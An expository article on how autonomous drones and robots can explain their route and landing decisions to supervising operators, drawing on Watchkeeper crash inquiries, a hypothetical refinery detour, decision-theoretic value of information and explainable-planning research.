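# Explaining the decisions of autonomous drones and robots to the people who operate them

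## How operators supervise autonomous drones and robots

Autonomous drones and robots choose some of their own movements while they work. A delivery drone chooses its own route around a stadium where it is not allowed to fly. A warehouse cart slows for a pedestrian or steers around a fallen pallet. People remain responsible for these machines. An operator supervises a drone or robot while it works and can stop or redirect it. One operator may watch several machines, and may do so from a control room out of sight of all of them.

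An operator supervising a machine that changes its own plan has to work out why it acted, sometimes within seconds, while a pilot steering a drone already knows why it turned. Accidents have followed when people got the reason wrong. An explanation is information that helps the operator understand why the machine chose an action. It may be a line of text, an outlined object in a camera image or a second route on a map.

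A machine's "decision" means only that its software selected one action when others were available. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) calls automation a tool and advises designers and pilots against words such as "teaming" and "assistant", which can mislead people about what a system can do.

### A detour at a refinery

In a hypothetical case, an inspection drone at a refinery flies at 10 metres per second. The direct route to its next inspection point is 400 metres long and takes 40 seconds. Without warning, the drone turns onto a 700-metre detour that takes 70 seconds. The operator sees the turn on a map and has 20 seconds to decide whether to override it, during which the drone covers 200 metres.

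A crane may have swung its boom across the direct route, the onboard software may have estimated strong gusts there, or the object detector may have misidentified a plume of steam as a boom.

| Cause of the detour | The operator lets it run | The operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| A real crane boom | The drone arrives 30 seconds late | The drone flies towards the boom |
| An estimate of strong gusts | The drone arrives 30 seconds late, for nothing if the estimate was too high | The drone saves 30 seconds if the estimate was too high; if it was right, gusts may push the drone into pipework |
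| A false detection | The drone arrives 30 seconds late, for nothing | The drone flies a clear leg and saves 30 seconds |

A needless detour uses half a minute of battery, while a wrong override can destroy the drone and whatever is under it. An override may still be justified, because the detour may pass over people at work or the battery may not have half a minute to spare. A detector that keeps reporting booms where there is only steam also has a fault that somebody needs to catch.

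### In the loop and on the loop

The "loop" in these phrases comes from robotics. In a drone or robot, sensors feed a controller, which sends commands to motors, and the resulting motion changes what the sensors pick up next. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point to an early drawing that extends this circuit to include a person who monitors, operates or reprograms the machine. They object to using "human in the loop" for decision software in fields such as healthcare and finance, where no such circuit exists and the phrase mostly serves to reassure.

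With a human in the loop, the machine takes no action until a person approves it. This suits separate choices with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). With a human on the loop, the machine acts without approval while a person watches and may intervene. The refinery drone works this way. With the human out of the loop, the machine may get some guidance at the start and then acts independently. This can be the only option where regular communication is impossible.

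Sources define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently, which matters when a manufacturer or a regulator promises human oversight. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reserves "in the loop" for constant physical control, so a person who approves every route but never touches the controls would not qualify. It defines "on the loop" as being able to override or intervene. Wilson and colleagues add that the phrase usually implies no duty to do so. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a still weaker role, in which people on the loop oversee operations that are too fast or involve too much data for manual control. They are not expected to step in before an error occurs, but they can switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. The refinery operator is in a somewhat better position, with 20 seconds to act, though that is hardly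 enough time to investigate.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes automatic drones from autonomous ones in *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020). An automatic drone flies a route that people defined before take-off, and the remote pilot has to take control when something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone can handle such events and fly safely without a pilot's intervention. The refinery drone is closer to the autonomous kind because it finds its own way round an unforeseen boom, but an operator is still accountable for it.

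The FAA classifies the automation of each task rather than the whole aircraft. Assistive automation helps a pilot who performs the task. Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to take over. Alternative automation needs no supervision while it runs, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot does the task when it can't. Autonomous automation performs a task that the pilot has no means of performing, so it has to behave correctly in every possible condition. A single drone can combine these types. On the refinery drone, choosing the route is a supervised task. Setting the speed of each rotor many times a second is an autonomous task because no person could do it by hand. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) instead ranks systems on five levels and treats the pilot's ability to override as the key transition among the higher levels.

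### What the operator can do

An operator on the loop can typically intervene in four ways. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) lists them as making a new plan, overriding a decision, reverting permissions and taking temporary control. At the refinery, the operator might make a new plan that sends the drone to another inspection point first, or override its decision and order it back onto the direct leg. The operator could also withdraw a permission, so that the drone must ask before it next leaves its planned route, or take control and fly it by hand.

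Permissions let an operator adjust how much freedom a machine has in the middle of a job. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes permissions worked out with emergency responders for DroneResponse, a system in which several drones search a river for a person in the water. An operator who trusts the detector can let a drone start tracking a possible victim without asking for confirmation, but might withdraw that permission in weather for which the vision model was not suitably trained.

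Operators can also supply facts and leave the choice to the software. In the river search, a drone compares how long the rescue boat will take to arrive with how long another drone would take to deliver a float, and the crew can correct the boat's arrival time. The refinery operator could delete a false boom from the map, if the interface permits it, and let the software choose again. Correcting a fact disrupts the plan less than giving an order, but the operator has to know that the boom was the reason for the turn.

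Even a safety feature may need a human decision. Many drones return to their launch point when the battery runs low. An exception came up in discussions with the US Navy about using floating drones in man-overboard searches. If a drone has found someone and no other help is near, the software turns off the automatic return so that the drone lands in the water and serves as a beacon. Agrawal and colleagues note that a person might still have reasons to turn it back on.

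Some operators may have no manual control. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. "Flight coordinators" would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. They would need no pilot certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. They would issue high-level commands through automated systems rather than fly the aircraft directly, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). Companies that rely on skilled pilots objected that this removes human intervention as a backstop. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). Operators who can only choose from a set of commands have a greater need to know which one fits the situation.

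### Where the turn can come from

The software on a drone or robot comes in layers, and a change of course can start in any of them.

Perception turns readings from cameras, laser scanners and satellite positioning into estimates of what is around the machine. In DroneResponse, onboard vision models detect people and recognise mist, rain and snow. A drone that detects rain during a search should fly lower and slower to keep its pictures usable. Perception models can miss real objects and report ones that aren't there.

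The planner is software that searches for a route or a sequence of actions using an explicit model, penalties and rules. The model might be a map of obstacles and no-fly zones, and the penalties might reflect flight time and risk. Suppose the refinery planner adds one penalty point per second of flight, giving the direct leg 40 points and the detour 70. The drone then takes the detour if estimated gusts add more than 30 points to the direct leg. A boom across the direct leg would instead remove that route from the search.

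Some machines use a learned controller, a neural network trained to convert sensor readings into actions, which has no written rules to inspect. If such a network made the refinery drone turn, an engineer could not look up an obstacle entry or a gust penalty. The engineer would find only a very large set of numerical weights that together produced the steering command.

A failsafe is a preset action that follows a fault or a lost signal. The usual failsafe on drones is to return to the launch point. The autopilot software that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang describe does this when the battery falls below a set level or the signal drops. If the launch point lies on the same side as the detour, the start of a flight home looks the same as the start of a detour.

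A runtime monitor is a simple program, thoroughly checked in advance, that overrides a more complex controller when a safety limit is about to be broken. For example, it might enforce a minimum distance from pipework. If the drone drifts too close, the monitor steers it off its planned path, regardless of commands from the planner or the neural network.

A drone can leave its line for different reasons that look the same on the operator's map for the first few seconds but need different responses. If the battery is failing, an order to resume the direct leg uses charge that the drone needs to get home. If the detector has mistaken steam for a steel boom, the same order is harmless and saves time. An error in one layer can also affect the next. When a false boom enters the map, the planner responds correctly to a wrong map, so an engineer who checked only the planner would find no fault.

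### Situation awareness and automation bias

The standard term for what the operator needs to know at that moment is situation awareness. The National Academies quote the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the "elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", Level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and Level 3 is projecting their status into the near future.

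At the refinery, an operator at level 1 sees that the drone has left the direct leg and is still flying at 10 metres per second. At level 2, the operator knows that it is avoiding a reported boom. At level 3, the operator expects it to pass round the obstacle and reach the inspection point 30 seconds late, and would notice if it did something else. With a moving dot on a map, operators can reach level 1 with very little effort, but the dot gives them very little of levels 2 and 3, which they need in order to intervene. The FAA also expects pilots to predict the behaviour of all their automated systems early enough to intervene.

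Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when contrary evidence is available. The refinery operator would show this bias by accepting the detour even though the drone's camera showed open sky where the boom should be. But an operator who distrusts the drone and overrides every unexpected turn will eventually send it into a real boom. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the machine's decisions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong.

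### Interpretable, post-hoc and faithful

Agrawal and colleagues call for explanations that include the information the machine had when it made a decision, the decision itself, and a rationale that a person can understand. For example, a drone might report that it detected mist and is flying lower and slower to see better.

How far people can rely on an explanation of a system's decision depends on how the explanation was produced. In an interpretable system, people can follow the workings directly. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) lists decision trees, linear regression and rule-based methods as interpretable models, and one of its criteria is whether a person could simulate the model by hand. Deep neural networks fail that test, so engineers use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a decision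 after the network has made it. One such method fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single case and takes the reasons from that model. Because the simple model is only an approximation, its reasons may differ from the network's.

The National Academies distinguish explainability, which looks back at the reasons for an action, from display transparency, which shows what the system is doing in real time. The committee believes that operators under time pressure will decide mainly from the live display, and that explanations will mostly improve their understanding for the next occasion. An operator with twenty seconds at a refinery is under that kind of pressure, but might still have time for a short explanation.

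A faithful explanation gives the real cause of a decision, not just a plausible reason. Engineers can test an explanation by removing the stated cause and running the software again. For example, if the stated reason for a drone's detour is a boom, they can delete the boom from the map. If the planner still picks the detour, the boom was not the sole cause. This test can miss a real cause when there is more than one. A boom and strong gusts might each be enough to divert the drone, in which case deleting only one of them from the model would not change the route.

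An explanation can be faithful to how the system made its decision even when the system was wrong about its surroundings. In the false-detection case, "the planner avoided an object that the detector classed as a crane boom" is faithful, although there is no boom. "A crane is blocking the route" is false, and it gives the operator no reason to check the camera image.

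## How an unexplained decision leads to an accident

An operator who doesn't know why a drone acted may override a correct action or fail to override a wrong one. The operator may also switch off a safeguard without understanding what it protects against, or send the drone back into the same fault because nobody has found out why the first attempt failed.

At the refinery, the operator might order the drone back towards a real boom, or let it fly over workers to avoid a plume of steam. An operator tired of false alarms might switch off obstacle detection, which would still be off when a real crane arrived. An operator who repeats the flight without learning about the steam will probably get the same detour again.

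The British Army's Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone with a wingspan of almost 11 metres and a maximum weight of 500 kilograms. It takes off and lands automatically. The crew send it commands from a container on the ground, and an onboard computer moves the control surfaces. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019) counted five wrecked out of a fleet of 54. In three of the losses, the software was wrong about whether the aircraft had landed.

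### WK050: a go-around cut short

On 13 June 2018, drone WK050 touched down beyond its planned point at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. The software did not register the landing. As the drone neared the end of the runway, it began an automatic go-around, powering up and climbing away to make another approach. The pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 metres up. It glided across a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond the planned touchdown point.

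Press accounts disagree on the most important sentence of the official report. According to Forces News, the drone would have completed its go-around if the crew had taken control. That makes little sense, since the crew's intervention ended the go-around. The pilots' forum thread *Pilot error brought down the Armies Watchkeeper* reproduces a passage from the news site The Register that quotes the sentence differently: "Had no action been taken by the crew", the drone would have completed the manoeuvre and the crew could have commanded another approach. In that version, the automatic action was correct and the override caused the crash.

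Neither account establishes what the pilot saw or believed. The Register's reporter inferred from the operators' actions that they "seemingly became confused". The pilot may have mistaken the climb for a malfunction, or may have recognised a go-around and judged it unsafe to let a drone that had just missed its landing fly on. A message explaining the climb could have prevented the first mistake but might not have prevented the second. In the WK050 accident, an operator clearly overrode a correct action, but the lack of an explanation may or may not have been the reason.

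The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the official report in response to a freedom of information request, but blacked out parts of it. One reason it gave was that publishing technical details of the contractor's system and processes would harm the contractor's commercial interests.

### How Watchkeeper registers a landing

In the two earlier accidents, the software made the opposite error: it registered a landing while the drone was still in the air. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the military investigation of the 2015 crash, gives the fullest account of the landing logic.

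Many aircraft have a switch on the landing gear that closes when the wheels take the aircraft's weight. A Watchkeeper prototype had one taken from an older drone, the Hermes 450. Some of those switches had failed on the Hermes, and Watchkeeper had to operate from rough airstrips that were likely to damage them. Thales, the prime contractor, therefore favoured using software to calculate whether the aircraft was on the ground. A switch remained on the nosewheel, but only to stop the laser and radar from operating on the ground. The landing software did not use it.

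The calculation begins at the "connect point", where the landing phase starts, roughly 110 metres above the ground. There the drone switches on two laser altimeters, which measure height by reflecting light off the surface below. When they give a height of less than 1 metre, the software opens a short window in which it checks for a touchdown. In a real landing the main wheels hit the runway and jolt the drone upwards, and then the nose drops. The software therefore takes a measure of vertical acceleration, *a*, in metres per second squared, and subtracts the pitch rate, *q*, in degrees per second, which is negative when the nose is dropping. It registers a touchdown if

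*a* − *q* > 7

for a tenth of a second. It then checks whether the drone has bounced. Once the bounce is over, the software sets the drone's state to "on ground". The tail surfaces then push the nose down so that the nosewheel grips the runway and can steer.

During this sequence, the drone automatically abandons the landing and goes around if it has not reached the rolling stage within 2.8 seconds of the first valid low reading. It also aborts if it strays from the glide path, comes too close to the ground too early or gets conflicting readings from its altimeters.

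Crews can override many of these aborts individually, which is useful when a sensor has failed and the drone still has to land. However, two of the override labels were swapped, which the inquiry lists as a known problem. "Altitude Deviation" suppressed the abort for being too close to the ground, and "Ground Proximity" suppressed the abort for leaving the glide path vertically. When an override is active and its abort condition occurs, the crew still see a message that the landing has been aborted, even though the drone continues to land.

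Another setting, Master Override, suppresses every automatic abort, so only the crew's own abort command still works. Thales recommended using the override when going around might put lives at greater risk than landing.

### WK031: a protection switched off

On 16 October 2014, a civilian contractor's crew was operating the drone WK031 on a training flight at West Wales Airport. As the weather worsened, the crew selected Master Override to rule out an automatic abort, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 181240*. FlightGlobal reported that the software registered a landing while the drone was still 10 to 15 feet (3 to 5 metres) above the ground. The drone pitched nose down and crashed.

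Master Override can also change the height at which the software starts checking for a touchdown. That height is normally 1 metre, but if Master Override is on and the altimeters fail or disagree late in the approach, the software stops using them and starts checking at 20 metres. The greater height allows for errors in the satellite-derived altitude, which could show the drone above the runway after it has landed. But it also means that a jolt or a drop of the nose well above the runway can register as a touchdown. WK031 registered its false landing within this larger range of heights.

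The crew sensibly wanted to land the drone before conditions deteriorated further. To weigh that against the risk, they needed to know that the "Override all aborts" setting could also change how the drone recognised the ground. The setting's name describes what the crew gain, but not this side effect.

### WK006: three attempts at the same landing

A year later, on 2 November 2015, an Army crew flew WK006 from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. Fog covered the airfield, with cloud below 100 feet and visibility of 200 metres at the time of landing. The crew expected cloud at the connect point. They followed a written low-cloud procedure and selected the Altitude Deviation override before their first approach.

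On each of three approaches, light from the drone's laser altimeters reflected off cloud just beneath it, so they gave a height of under 1 metre while the drone was more than 300 feet (90 metres) up.

| Approach | Altimeter readings at the connect point | What the software registered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 15:38 | 0.53 m and 0.85 m | No touchdown | Automatic abort |
| Second, 15:42 | 0.25 m and 0.78 m | A touchdown and a bounce | Automatic abort |
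| Third, 15:49 | 0.34 m and 0.94 m | A touchdown, a bounce and then "on ground" | No abort, because Master Override was on; the drone crashed |

An ordinary manoeuvre caused the false touchdowns. The drone reached the connect point slightly above its glide path and dipped its nose to join it, at up to 12 degrees per second. With *q* at −12, *a* − *q* exceeds 7 whenever *a* is greater than −5, even without a jolt from a runway. The drone would not make this manoeuvre at the proper height of 1 metre. The rule failed because cloud had caused the window to open a hundred metres too early.

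Each abort came with a caution on the crew's screens, LAND STATUS TIMEOUT. The caution was accurate, because the landing had exceeded its time limit, but it explained only the last step in the chain of events. The crew could not tell from it that the timer had started because two altimeters had measured the distance to a cloud.

After the first abort, the crew sent the landing command again in case the drone had not received it, and expected the drone to resume its approach. Instead, it turned towards the start of the landing route, and they aborted manually. After the second abort, they talked to the authorising officer, who had approved the flight. The officer did not put on a headset, so could not discuss the problem fully. At 15:45 the crew selected Master Override.

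That removed the one protection that had worked. The time limit had ended both earlier attempts before a false touchdown could turn into a false landing. On the third approach, the time limit expired as before, but the drone continued. Less than a second later, at 325 feet, the software set its state to "on ground".

For the next 57 seconds nothing looked wrong as the drone descended steadily along its glide path. At 136 feet the software rejected the readings of both altimeters, but it kept the "on ground" state that those readings had made possible. At 7 metres above the runway, where the drone would normally flare gently, the software skipped to the next step and pushed the nose down because the state was already "on ground". Less than two seconds later, the drone hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees.

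During those 57 seconds, the crew failed to override a wrong action. Their abort command still worked under Master Override, and any abort resets the state to "in air", so a crew who knew about the false state could have cleared it by pressing one key. The only signs they had were a repeat of the timeout caution and a brief "Air Jump" message, the software's term for a bounce. Because a drone cannot bounce in mid-air, the message was a clue, but only to someone who knew that the software must register a touchdown before it can register a bounce.

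### How much better information could have done

The crew had time to look for the cause. WK006 had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had been flying for less than five. The airfield expected no other traffic and would most likely have extended the landing slot. The captain felt pressure to land. Darkness was also a concern, because the crew were not familiar with landing the drone at night, but sunset was at 16:43 and nearly an hour of daylight remained after the third approach.

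The Defence Safety Authority (2016) called the crew's selection of Master Override premature. It found no evidence that anyone had formally tried to manage the risk beforehand, and noted that crews of other military drones, such as the RAF's Reaper, routinely ask their commanders and the manufacturer for advice in flight. The authorising officer had no specific training in authorising Watchkeeper flights. The flying supervisor was not qualified on the aircraft and learned of the trouble only when the aircraft crashed.

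Better information for the crew was one of several possible remedies. The inquiry named three causes: cloud at the connect point, the software's use of altimeter readings there, and flawed software logic. It recommended changing the software so that it could not register a touchdown in the air. That change would have saved WK006 regardless of what the crew understood. Stricter weather limits might have saved it too. The aircraft's documents set no formal limits on cloud or visibility for landing, and because there was a low-cloud procedure, the crew regarded landing in cloud as normal. In comments reported in The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who headed the safety authority, also objected that the user documents described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. He wrote that this was untrue and had probably led operators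 to overestimate what it could do.

The designers, the document writers and the supervisors had each failed to stop the problem, so an explanation would have been the crew's last defence. It would still have been worth having, because the same fault appeared three times in 12 minutes and did no damage the first two times.

### Written rules can be opaque too

Opacity, which people often treat as a problem with neural networks, can also occur in systems without them, such as Watchkeeper's landing logic. That logic consisted of thresholds and conditions that an engineer had written down, and anyone with the specification could work through them by hand.

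The crew did not have that specification during the flight. It belonged to the Israeli company Elbit Systems, and even the investigators had to read it under the supervision of Thales and a joint venture of the two companies. Reading it would not have been enough, because each rule has a reasonable purpose. The altimeters come on early so that the drone can test them, the calculation replaces a fragile switch, and the override lets a crew land with a broken sensor. The accident happened because these rules combined with low cloud and a dip of the nose, and nobody could have found that combination by checking the rules one at a time.

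The organisations responsible for the aircraft did not fully understand it either. After two further crashes in 2017, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a later head of the safety authority, criticised both Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" (Ripley, *UK safety watchdog highlights Watchkeeper UAV shortfalls*). He also said they had left the people who fly it with a disproportionate level of complexity. This is harder to fix than poor wording on a screen, because designers cannot write a caution that names a failure they have not foreseen. They can, however, show the raw readings and let the crew notice that two of them disagree.

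### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone struck a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, at about 09:49, and a second MK30 struck the same crane at about 09:58. The US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

The times alone do not show that the second drone crashed because nobody knew why the first had. A missing explanation matters when a machine has made a choice that its operator misreads. If neither drone detected the crane, each flew its route into it, and there was no change of plan to explain. In that case, the second drone needed better detection, an up-to-date map or an order to stay away from where the first had just crashed. An operator could give that order without knowing the cause of the first crash. Nine minutes may be enough time to do so, provided that somebody learns of the first collision quickly and has the authority to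 stop the other flights.

### What an explanation is worth

An explanation can prevent an accident only if it changes what the operator does. Decision theorists measure the benefit of information as the "value of information", which is the expected loss without the information minus the expected loss with it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crane really is in the way for 80% of the refinery drone's detours and the other 20% are false detections. This example ignores gusts for simplicity. An operator loses 100 points for overriding a justified detour, 50 for allowing a needless one, and none for a correct choice. The 50-point penalty is high for half a minute of battery but reasonable if the detour passes over people at work.

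Without an explanation, an operator who always accepts the detour loses an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 points, while one who always overrides it loses an average of 0.8 × 100 = 80. The best policy is therefore to accept the detour. Overriding is better only when the probability of a real crane is below one third.

Now the drone adds the message "crane detected". It appears in 95% of cases with a real crane but also in 60% of cases without one, because the same detector that caused the detour produces it. When the message appears, the probability of a real crane rises from 80% to about 86%, and the operator leaves the detour alone, as before. When it doesn't appear, the probability drops to exactly one third, where leaving the detour and overriding it have the same expected loss. The operator can do no better than before, so the overall expected loss stays at 10, even though the message is faithful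 and might well reassure the operator.

A camera frame does better. Suppose the frame seems to show a crane in 95% of real cases and 10% of false ones. If a crane appears, the operator accepts the detour, and false detections that look like cranes add an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1. If no crane appears, the probability of a real one is about 18%, and the operator should override the detour. Real cranes that the frame failed to show then add 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 4. The total expected loss is 5, half of what it was.

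| What the operator gets | Best response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leave the detour alone | 10 |
| "Crane detected" | Leave it alone with or without the message | 10 |
| A camera frame | Leave it if a crane appears, otherwise override | 5 |

The frame is useful because it looks different in the two situations the operator has to tell apart. WK006's timeout caution had the same weakness as the "crane detected" message, because it could appear after either a touchdown that went wrong on the runway or a false reading in the air. A display with a laser height of half a metre next to a satellite-derived height of about a hundred metres would have shown the operator which had happened.

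The frame's value also depends on how often the drone is right. If the refinery drone's detours were justified 99% of the time, an operator who left them all alone would lose only 0.5 points on average. One who overrode the drone whenever the frame looked empty would lose 5 points, because most of the empty-looking frames would have missed a real crane. With these numbers, once the drone is right more than 90% of the time, an operator who acts on the frame does more harm than one who ignores it, and only a more accurate check would help.

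The sum assumes that operators know these rates and respond to them sensibly, but they may not, especially if they are prone to automation bias.

### Broken parts and lost seconds

Some accidents leave the operator with no good options. Ripley reports that investigators of the Watchkeeper crash of 24 March 2017 believed a failure in the flight-control computer had disabled a back-up component. Telling the crew why the aircraft was no longer responding properly would not have repaired it. An earlier warning that the back-up was not working might have helped, if it came while the drone could still land.

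A faulty sensor can also make the explanation itself misleading. On 3 February 2017, ice formed in the drone's pitot head, the probe used to measure its airspeed. The flight-control system eventually responded to the bad data, and the drone stalled. If software reports only the airspeed it used, it explains its decision accurately but gives the crew the same wrong number. The crew also needs information that doesn't come from the probe, such as ground speed or a warning of icing conditions.

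An explanation also has to arrive in time for the operator to act on it. Once WK006 began to push its nose down, the crew had less than two seconds, and no message could have helped them. An explanation could have helped in the minute before, or better still after the first abort. The refinery operator has 20 seconds to notice the turn, look at the frame, decide and send a command. If the operator manages this in only half the cases and leaves the detour alone in the rest, the expected loss is 7.5 points rather than 5. If the frame always arrives too late, the expected loss is 10, the same as with no explanation.

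## Explaining decisions made by planners and rules

The landing software on Watchkeeper WK006 contained the reasons that its crew lacked, in the form of written rules and numbers. Planners and other rule-based systems also store the facts, costs and conditions behind a decision separately, so a program can look them up, change them and rerun the decision. An explanation produced this way comes from the computation that chose the action, so it is more likely to be faithful than a post-hoc explanation.

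A printout of the whole computation would not help an operator, because a planner may score thousands of partial routes with numbers that mean nothing outside the program. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, also warn against stating the obvious, such as that an action brought the machine closer to its goal. In their view, people who ask for an explanation want a specific piece of knowledge that they lack and assume the system has.

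### What changed

When a robot turns unexpectedly, its operator often does not know what event caused the turn. Fox and colleagues describe a way to identify that event, using an underwater inspection robot as an example. After the planner produces a plan, monitoring software lists the facts the plan depends on, such as a connection between two waypoints. If a new observation contradicts one of these facts, the software reports the fact and the action that can no longer go ahead. In the example, the robot observed 215 seconds into its mission that it could not pass between waypoints 32 and 36. It was due to make that crossing at 401 seconds, so the software could explain the need for a new plan about three minutes before the old one would have failed.

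The refinery drone's list would include "the direct leg is clear". When the detector reports a boom, that fact no longer holds, and the operator could see the message "New route: direct leg no longer clear". The message explains why the drone made a new plan, but not why it chose a 700-metre detour.

### The price of the direct leg

A planner can reject every route that touches a boom, or it can penalize routes according to their risk of collision. Suppose the refinery planner scores each route by adding its flight time in seconds to 500 times the probability of a collision, then picks the route with the lowest score. It will accept up to five extra seconds of flight to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

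| Route | Flight time | Collision probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct leg | 40 s | 10% | 40 + 500 × 0.10 = 90 |
| Detour | 70 s | 0.2% | 70 + 500 × 0.002 = 71 |

The detour scores better by 19 points. The comparison "71 against 90" is of little use to an operator, but an operator can judge whether cutting the risk from 10% to 0.2% is worth 30 more seconds in the air.

The same formula shows how far off the planner's risk estimate would have to be to change the choice. The two routes are tied when 40 + 500*p* = 71, or *p* = 0.062. If the true risk on the direct leg is below 6.2%, the drone should have flown straight on. An operator who can see the crane only has to judge whether the risk is well below that figure.

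Somebody also chose the weight of 500, and an operator might disagree with it. With a 10% risk on the direct leg, the detour has the lower cost for any weight above about 306, so an operator could give safety a considerably lower weight and still choose the detour. But the detour is the wrong choice if the "boom" is steam and the direct leg is just as safe, because the direct leg's cost is then only 41.

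### From a question to a second plan

With two routes, the software can keep the rejected route's score. A longer mission has too many alternatives for that, so the operator's question has to specify which one to compare with the plan. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, found that people's questions usually do. They showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and about 90% fitted the contrastive form "why A rather than B?" In the largest group, 75 questions, people asked why an action was in the plan at all.

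Their method turns such a question into a constraint and solves the problem again. Suppose the refinery operator asks why the drone isn't flying the direct leg. The software creates a new fact, "has flown the direct leg", which only that action can make true, and adds it to the mission's goal. The unmodified planner solves this new problem and returns a plan that costs 90. A separate program checks that the plan is valid under the original model, and the interface shows both plans side by side. To rule an action out, the software adds a fact such as "has not flown the detour", which is true at the start, becomes false if the drone takes the detour, and must still be true at the end.

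The operator can then ask about something else, or add a further constraint to the last answer. Suppose the operator asks why the drone doesn't hover for 15 seconds and then take the direct leg. The planner's model assumes the boom stays where it is, so the total for waiting is 15 + 90 = 105. If the operator knows that the crane will finish its lift within those 15 seconds, the real total is 15 + 40 + 1 = 56, which is lower than the detour's. An error in the model can make the second plan wrong, but here the odd answer shows the operator that the model doesn't account for the lift ending.

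Even when the model is correct, a question that adds a constraint can lead to a better plan. An ideal planner would never find a better plan under an extra constraint, but practical planners often stop at one that is good but not the best. When Krarup and colleagues tested a planner with randomly generated questions, many of the resulting constraints on harder problems led to better plans than the originals.

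### When a worse plan is not yet a reason

A comparison shows the operator that an alternative is worse without explaining why. In the warehouse example that Krarup and colleagues use, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets. The planner assigns both pallets to Jerry, and the job takes 20.0 minutes. A user might wonder why Tom doesn't pick up the second pallet, which it passes early on. If Tom has to carry it, the job takes 23.5 minutes, because the rules don't let robots prepare a shelf while holding a pallet. Tom has to go to the destination, prepare the shelf, come back for the pallet and make the trip again. The new plan includes these steps, but the interface doesn't point to the rule.

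Planners can also satisfy a constraint without doing what the user intended. When a question required Tom to prepare shelf 4, the planner had him prepare it and then carry on as before, although no pallet needed that shelf. A refinery planner that had to enter the direct leg might enter it, turn round and take the detour anyway. Fox and colleagues met the same problem when they asked why one of two planetary rovers did all the work in an alternative plan. They required the planner to use the other rover, and it added a single pointless drive. The researchers examined the problem themselves and found the real reason, which was that the idle rover couldn't reach one of the sites and lacked the right camera for another task.

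Twenty people tried the warehouse system. Ten saw the two plans with the differences highlighted and the costs marked, and on the whole they somewhat agreed that the explanations were satisfying. The other ten saw the plans without the highlighting or marked costs and were neutral. Some participants in the first group still wanted the rules or the logic behind each choice. The study measured satisfaction, not whether people would have made better decisions.

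Sometimes there is no alternative plan to compare with the original. If the refinery planner treats the boom as a wall, no valid plan includes the direct leg, and the useful answer is that the leg is not clear. Software can easily find the failed condition when it belongs to the action the operator asked about. Explaining the failure is much harder when the action is possible now but makes the goal unreachable later, because the software then has to prove that every continuation fails. A planner's failure to find a plan doesn't prove this, since it may have run out of time.

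### Correcting the operator's picture

Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the operator's understanding of the site is out of date. Supplying the missing fact would then be quicker than presenting a second plan. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) search for the smallest correction to a person's understanding that makes the machine's plan look like the best available.

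Call the machine's model *R* and the operator's model *H*. Each contains the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and costs of every action. Let π be the best plan in *R*, let *C*(π, *H*) be what that plan costs in the operator's model, and let best(*H*) be the cost of the cheapest plan there. The operator needs an explanation when

*C*(π, *H*) > best(*H*)

An explanation *E* is a set of changes to *H*, each of which brings it into line with *R*. It is complete if, in the corrected model,

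*C*(π, *H* + *E*) = best(*H* + *E*)

The smallest set that achieves this is the "minimally complete explanation".

Suppose the refinery operator thinks both routes have a collision risk of 0.2%. The direct leg then scores 41 and the detour 71, where lower is better, so the detour looks like a mistake. The drone's map differs from the operator's in three ways: it has a boom across the direct leg, new scaffolding on a tank that neither route passes, and a closed landing pad at the far end of the site. Adding just the boom to the operator's map raises the direct leg's score to 90 and makes the detour the best plan. The explanation is therefore "there is a boom across the direct leg", and it leaves out the scaffolding and the landing pad.

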